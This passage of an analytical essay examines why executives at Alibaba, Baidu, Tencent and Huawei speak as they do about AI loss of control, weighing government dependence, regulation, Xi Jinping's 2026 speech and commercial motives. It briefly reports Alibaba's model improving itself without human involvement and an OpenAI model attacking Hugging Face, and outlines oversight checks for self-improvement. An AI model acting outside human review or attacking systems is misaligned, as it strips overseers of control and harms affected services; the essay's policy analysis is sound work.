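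A company could get some protection against that with little effort. It could keep an older model, which the new one has never been able to alter, and use it to check every change. It could also require an engineer to approve each round of self-improvement before the next begins, and decide beforehand what result would end the run. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max went through only about one round a day, so a person could have reviewed every round without delaying the work by much. If rounds start to take minutes, reviewing every one will cause a much greater delay.

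## How far does dependence on the government explain what they say?

All four companies need things that only the Chinese government can give them, and their leaders rarely criticise it in public. This dependence explains some of their wording, such as Tencent's promise that people will control AI. It doesn't explain why the leaders differ so much, or why they have said so little about losing control of AI since July 2026, when Xi Jinping raised the subject himself.

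### What the government can withhold

Baidu can't run driverless taxis in a Chinese city until officials approve them. Tencent needs a licence for every game it sells in China. Regulators issued no new game licences for more than eight months from July 2021. In December 2023 they proposed limits on what players could spend, and Tencent's shares fell 12% in a day.

All four companies sell cloud services or equipment to government bodies and state-owned companies, and Huawei depends on these customers most. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, expects the first users of Huawei's Atlas 950 computing clusters to be Huawei itself, state-backed clouds, telecom operators and state-owned companies.

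The supply of chips depends on Beijing as well as Washington. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators had told companies including Alibaba to stop buying a chip Nvidia designed for China. Triolo also expects the government to help decide how SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, divides its most advanced production between Huawei and other designers. Alibaba's T-Head had shipped 560,000 AI chips by April 2026, according to 每经网's *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* (2026). If T-Head and Baidu's Kunlun want more of SMIC's most advanced production, they will need officials' support.

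Huawei has also needed the state's protection from the United States, which restricted sales to it in May 2019. In December 2018, Canadian police arrested its finance chief, Ren Zhengfei's daughter Meng Wanzhou, at America's request, and Chinese diplomats pressed for her release for almost three years. Huawei's accounts for 2022 include about 6.6 billion yuan in government grants, which is roughly 1% of revenue and far less than the orders are worth. Huawei's large role in China's AI chip market is also partly a result of American policy. Reuters attributes it directly to the export controls that have restricted Nvidia's sales since 2023.

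The government needs the companies too. Graylin reports that Beijing judges regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability, and a large technology company can help with all of these. Huawei would also be very hard to replace. Leaders of these companies therefore have more room to speak than the founder of a small start-up, though it is hard to know how much more until someone goes too far.

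### Permission to release a model

China's main rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require companies that offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion to carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. A technical standard from February 2024 explains what the assessment involves. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it shouldn't answer and at most 5% of those it should.

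The first group of risks in that standard is content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and breaches of privacy. A company can pass by controlling what its model writes. The rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, so they would not have stopped Alibaba from letting Qwen3.8-Max work on its own improvement for a month. Loss of control could begin during that kind of work, before any release. Baidu or Alibaba can therefore satisfy the regulator without having an opinion on loss of control.

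Officials have since added many rules, which The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026) describes as an increasingly complex set. But the additions have not always made regulation stricter. The AI clause added to China's revised Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Developers can evidently release models without publishing safety tests, since only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported any safety results with a release in the past year, according to Concordia AI figures in a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review.

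On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents, to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that companies would have to register before exporting them. The rules would ban the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict the export of any model trained on "important data", whatever its size. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps.

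Alibaba and Tencent give away models partly to attract cloud customers, so these rules would give officials a say in how they sell their cloud services. Officials appeared lenient at first. Six days after the proposal, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and could release their models openly. Tencent published Hy4's weights on 20 November, five days after the deadline for public comments.

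### The speech that cost Ant its listing

On 24 October 2020, Jack Ma told a finance conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that the international banking rules were like an old people's club. Ma controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company about a third owned by Alibaba. Ant was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest stock market listing in history. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day. Ma stayed out of public view for almost three months. In April 2021, the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan.

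Regulators had other reasons to suspend Ant's share listing. Ant arranged a huge volume of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks would have taken nearly all the losses if borrowers had stopped paying. Few people know how much the speech influenced the decision, but other executives could see that the suspension came ten days after it.

Ma had complained that regulators were too cautious, which is almost the opposite of warning about AI. The episode could still discourage executives from telling officials in public that they have missed something important, for example by saying that China's rules wouldn't stop an AI system from escaping. An executive who says only that AI carries risks is agreeing with the government.

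Executives can still complain about regulation. Robin Li told TIME that regulators should stay half a step behind the technology, and Baidu suffered no obvious penalty. Ma might have made the same argument, but Li made it more politely and praised the existing regulations for guiding AI. So an executive could probably ask just as politely for stricter rules on loss of control, especially now that Xi has asked for them.

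### Pony Ma talks about the stars

By the summer of 2021 the crackdown had spread to most of China's large internet companies. Pony Ma spoke at WAIC on 8 July by audio only. Feng, in *Tencent boss Pony Ma promotes 'tech for good' at Shanghai AI conference*, reports that Ma talked about Tencent's search for new stars with the National Astronomical Observatory. He also said AI had made life more convenient, with examples from health care and city government, and repeated the slogan "tech for good". He did not mention the crackdown. Ma had not appeared in public since March, and Feng thought even an audio appearance could mean he was in favour with Beijing.

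Regulators had by then fined Tencent five times for irregularities in mergers, 500,000 yuan each time. In 2020 Tencent took in enough revenue to cover all five fines about every three minutes. It had much more reason to worry about what the regulators might do next. Two days after the speech, they blocked its plan to merge Huya and Douyu, two websites where people watch others play games.

Ma had used the same conference in 2018 to warn about computer viruses and fraud. Feng's short account of the 2021 talk contains no such warning, and the search for new stars is a very safe subject for an executive. This is the clearest sign in Ma's record that political pressure made his public statements blander. But the pressure concerned competition, data and the power of large companies, and talking about fraud would hardly have made it worse. Ma may just have wanted to attract as little attention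 as possible.

### Seats at Xi's meeting

Xi met private entrepreneurs in Beijing on 17 February 2025, which many people took as a sign that the crackdown was over. Jack Ma sat in the front row, Pony Ma attended, and Ren Zhengfei spoke. The founders of DeepSeek, Unitree, Xiaomi and the carmaker BYD were also there. Viewers could not find Robin Li in the television footage, and Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by about 7% that day, which suggests that investors put a high value on the government's favour.

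Three days later, Eddie Wu told analysts that AGI was Alibaba's first and foremost goal, and the following week Alibaba announced its 380 billion yuan investment plan. The meeting can't have caused the plan, because Alibaba could not have prepared it in a few days. But the government had been growing friendlier towards private companies for some time, and this probably made Wu more comfortable announcing such an ambitious plan and speaking more boldly about AI. He used that freedom to talk about opportunity.

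### What Xi said in July 2026

Xi opened WAIC on 17 July 2026 with a speech that made four recommendations, the first on openness and innovation and the second on safety. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, asked how people should get along with thinking machines. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". Near the end, he said people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" because AI is advancing so fast. The bilingual text from Yunnan's foreign affairs office contains *shikong* (loss of control) once and *kekong* (controllable) twice.

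Chinese officials had been talking about human control of AI for years. A committee under the science ministry wrote in a 2021 ethics code that AI must always remain under human control, using the same Chinese words as Xi. At WAIC in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said that people should harness and control AI however the technology evolves, according to Geopolitechs. Rebecca Arcesati, in comments collected by DigiChina, found Xi's use of *shikong* ("loss of control") new and more interesting. He had warned of loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026, but he was discussing future technologies in general. She did not know of him applying the idea specifically to AI before.

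Arcesati was not sure that Xi shared Western safety researchers' worry about alignment. She saw one hint of it in his phrase "inherent and secondary risks", since an inherent risk could come from a flaw in the model itself. The hint is weak because China's 2024 AI safety framework also used "inherent" for more ordinary flaws such as bias and unreliable answers. Arcesati also pointed to an essay published the day before the speech in the Party's leading theory journal. If that essay reflects the leadership's thinking, human control includes preserving people's own judgement and power when AI is widespread, which a society could fail to do even if every AI system followed its instructions.

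Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, pointed out that Xi gave safety a prominent position in his speech, whereas Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end or mention it briefly in a list. He had also discussed it at some length at a science conference a few days earlier. Lu thinks officials considered the dangers remote while Chinese models lagged, and became more interested as the models approached the frontier. She left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic, and whether action would follow.

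Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, predicted more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. She also thought Xi was not ready to give up open-source AI, because its popularity abroad gives China a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

Events since then partly support Schaefer. The government has proposed its export rules and is drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. But the export rules, as described so far, depend heavily on a model's training data, which would do more to stop secrets leaking than to keep a dangerous model from leaving China. Arcesati had raised this possibility in July. The exemption for websites and apps makes sense for either purpose, because a company that runs a model on its own computers keeps its secrets and can switch the model off.

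Regulators' priorities may also change more slowly than Xi's speeches. Four days before Xi spoke, Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported on a state-led project to test models for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). A company that wanted to please its regulator that week would have worked on those problems.

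### Did the leaders follow Xi?

Chinese technology companies can respond quickly when Xi says something they consider important. On 17 August 2021, during the crackdown, he called for "common prosperity", a fairer distribution of wealth. The next day, Tencent promised 50 billion yuan for the cause, and Alibaba promised 100 billion about two weeks later.

No such rush followed Xi's warning about loss of control. The phrase does not appear in the reports of Eddie Wu's speech in September, Eric Xu's published answer about a slowdown, Tencent's notes from LinkTime or the coverage of Robin Li's two appearances in November. None of these is a full transcript, so somebody may have used it. But Huawei and Tencent published their own accounts of their executives' remarks, and could easily have included it if they had thought it would help them.

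Some of Tencent's language fits the idea that companies follow the government. Its November notes say that people must control AI, much as Xi had said in July. The resemblance is closer in Zhu Dianjun's speech about agents on 15 September. The official WAIC statement, printed in the People's Daily, says that agents need clear limits on what they may decide and do, and a way to trace their actions. Two months later, at a state-organised event, Zhu described much the same safeguards for Tencent's agents. But these are also sensible engineering measures that Tencent might have adopted anyway.

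The slogan in the talk attributed to Pony Ma, "people first, AI for good", is harder to interpret. It became public three weeks after Xi told WAIC that countries should take a people-centred approach and develop AI for good. But Tencent adopted "tech for good" in 2019, and Ma was calling for people-centred technology in 2023. He could have been following Xi or repeating what he and Tencent had said before.

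Robin Li's warning about loss of control doesn't fit this explanation, since it came three years too early. But the government may still have had some influence on it. In April 2023, a month before Li spoke, the Politburo called for attention to both developing AGI and preventing its risks. That may have made the subject safer to raise, though Li used stronger words than the Politburo.

Dependence on the government explains Eddie Wu's statements least well. In August 2025 the government published its "AI Plus" plan, which aimed for 70% adoption of smart devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. An executive who wanted to echo the plan would have talked about factories and hospitals, but a month later Wu presented a roadmap to superintelligence. At the next Apsara Conference, Alibaba advertised that its model had improved itself with no human involvement. Xi had said two months earlier that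 AI must always remain under human control. If people had closely supervised the experiment, Alibaba could have said so and avoided seeming to contradict him. Zhejiang's official newspaper praised the work anyway, so local officials may not have noticed a conflict.

Eric Xu's call for speed, also two months after Xi's speech, did not repeat Xi's warning, but it was politically safe. Xi had said that AI should be a fine steed that runs both fast and steadily. The WAIC statement included a request that the world's leading AI companies develop AI prudently and fit their models with guardrails. Xu argued that the Americans were ahead, which would mean the request applied mainly to them. He also spoke a week before a planned meeting between Xi and President Trump, at which Graylin and colleagues thought AI governance might come up. If Xu had endorsed an American slowdown then, he would have risked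 taking a position before China's negotiators did.

Comparing dates also makes it hard to isolate the effect of Xi's speech. An OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face in the same month, and American executives called for a slowdown in September. If a Chinese executive had started to worry about loss of control that autumn, any of the three could have been the cause. The lack of any obvious change is more informative than a change would have been, because all three gave the leaders a reason to talk about the danger.

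Dependence on the government seems to affect what these leaders avoid saying much more than what they say. They don't attack regulators the way Jack Ma did, or side with foreign companies against Chinese policy. Within those limits, Wu can predict superintelligence while Li doubts that AGI is possible.

### Money, distance and belief

All four companies depend on the same government, so this can't easily explain why their leaders disagree. What they sell explains their differences better. Wu sells computing power and predicts that machines will do a thousand times as much thinking as people. Li needs customers for applications and complains that the industry has too few useful ones. Xu sells chips for training models and wants developers to train them faster. Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that AI was one of the company's biggest growth opportunities,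 according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Sees AI as Major Growth Opportunity, Supervisory Board Chief Says*. Huawei expects as many as 900 billion active agents by 2035, about 100 for every person, and counts agent security among the crucial technologies.

Commercial interest doesn't explain everything these leaders say. Yao Shunyu's warning about biological weapons had no obvious benefit for Tencent's sales. Commercial interest is also hard to separate from politics. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reports that Xu called self-sufficiency in chips a path China must take. Self-sufficiency is government policy, and calling for it also promotes Huawei.

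The leaders may instead be relaxed because their models are too weak to frighten them. This fits Lu's account of how officials changed their minds, and it would explain why Tencent's most alarming warning came from someone who had worked at OpenAI. But Li warned about loss of control in 2023, when Chinese models were further behind than they are now. The explanation also fits Alibaba poorly. Five days after Xu said that Chinese developers might be too far behind to feel the danger, Alibaba presented an improved Qwen3.8-Max. 李 places its test score in the same top group as the scores of the best Anthropic and OpenAI models. A good score on general tasks doesn't show that Alibaba has seen dangerous behaviour, but it makes ignorance a less convincing explanation for the company's attitude.

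Or the leaders may mean what they say. Business Report's *The US and China diverge*, which summarises a New York Times article, says that China has generally viewed AI as a manageable technology whose benefits outweigh its risks. Ren and Li have both expressed similar views for years, during the crackdown and the thaw that followed, to Chinese and foreign audiences. People who don't mean what they say tend to change it to suit their audience. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues on similar grounds that Chinese scientists who do warn about AI are sincere. Most of the statements it cites are in Chinese and come from domestic events, so they were probably not meant to impress foreigners, though they might have been meant to impress officials.

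### Why their speeches can't settle it

An executive who says that AI must stay under human control and that China should develop it quickly could be repeating government policy, selling chips, or speaking without ever having seen a model misbehave. They could also sincerely believe that factories matter more than superintelligence, or be badly frightened and want to avoid trouble. Hearing the statement repeatedly wouldn't help to establish which of these explanations apply.

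The causes also affect one another. The government supports practical uses of AI, which makes them profitable, and people who spend decades in a profitable business usually come to believe in it. Chip shortages keep Chinese models behind, which gives developers another reason to focus on applications. An executive might not know which of these causes came first.

People who change jobs provide slightly better evidence. Zhang Yaqin signed the 2023 statement on extinction after leaving Baidu's presidency for Tsinghua, a state university. He still depended on the Chinese state but no longer had to answer to Baidu's shareholders or customers. This suggests that running a company may discourage such warnings more than living under the Chinese government does. But one person is far too few to be confident of this, and Zhang's views may have changed as AI improved.

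The companies' private comments to regulators would be more useful. They had until 15 November 2026 to comment on the export rules, and they can comment on the standard for agents. If Alibaba asked officials to require human approval for each round of self-improvement, that would be good evidence that someone there was worried, because the rule would slow Alibaba's own work. If it asked them to remove such a requirement, its leaders' general support for human control would mean much less.
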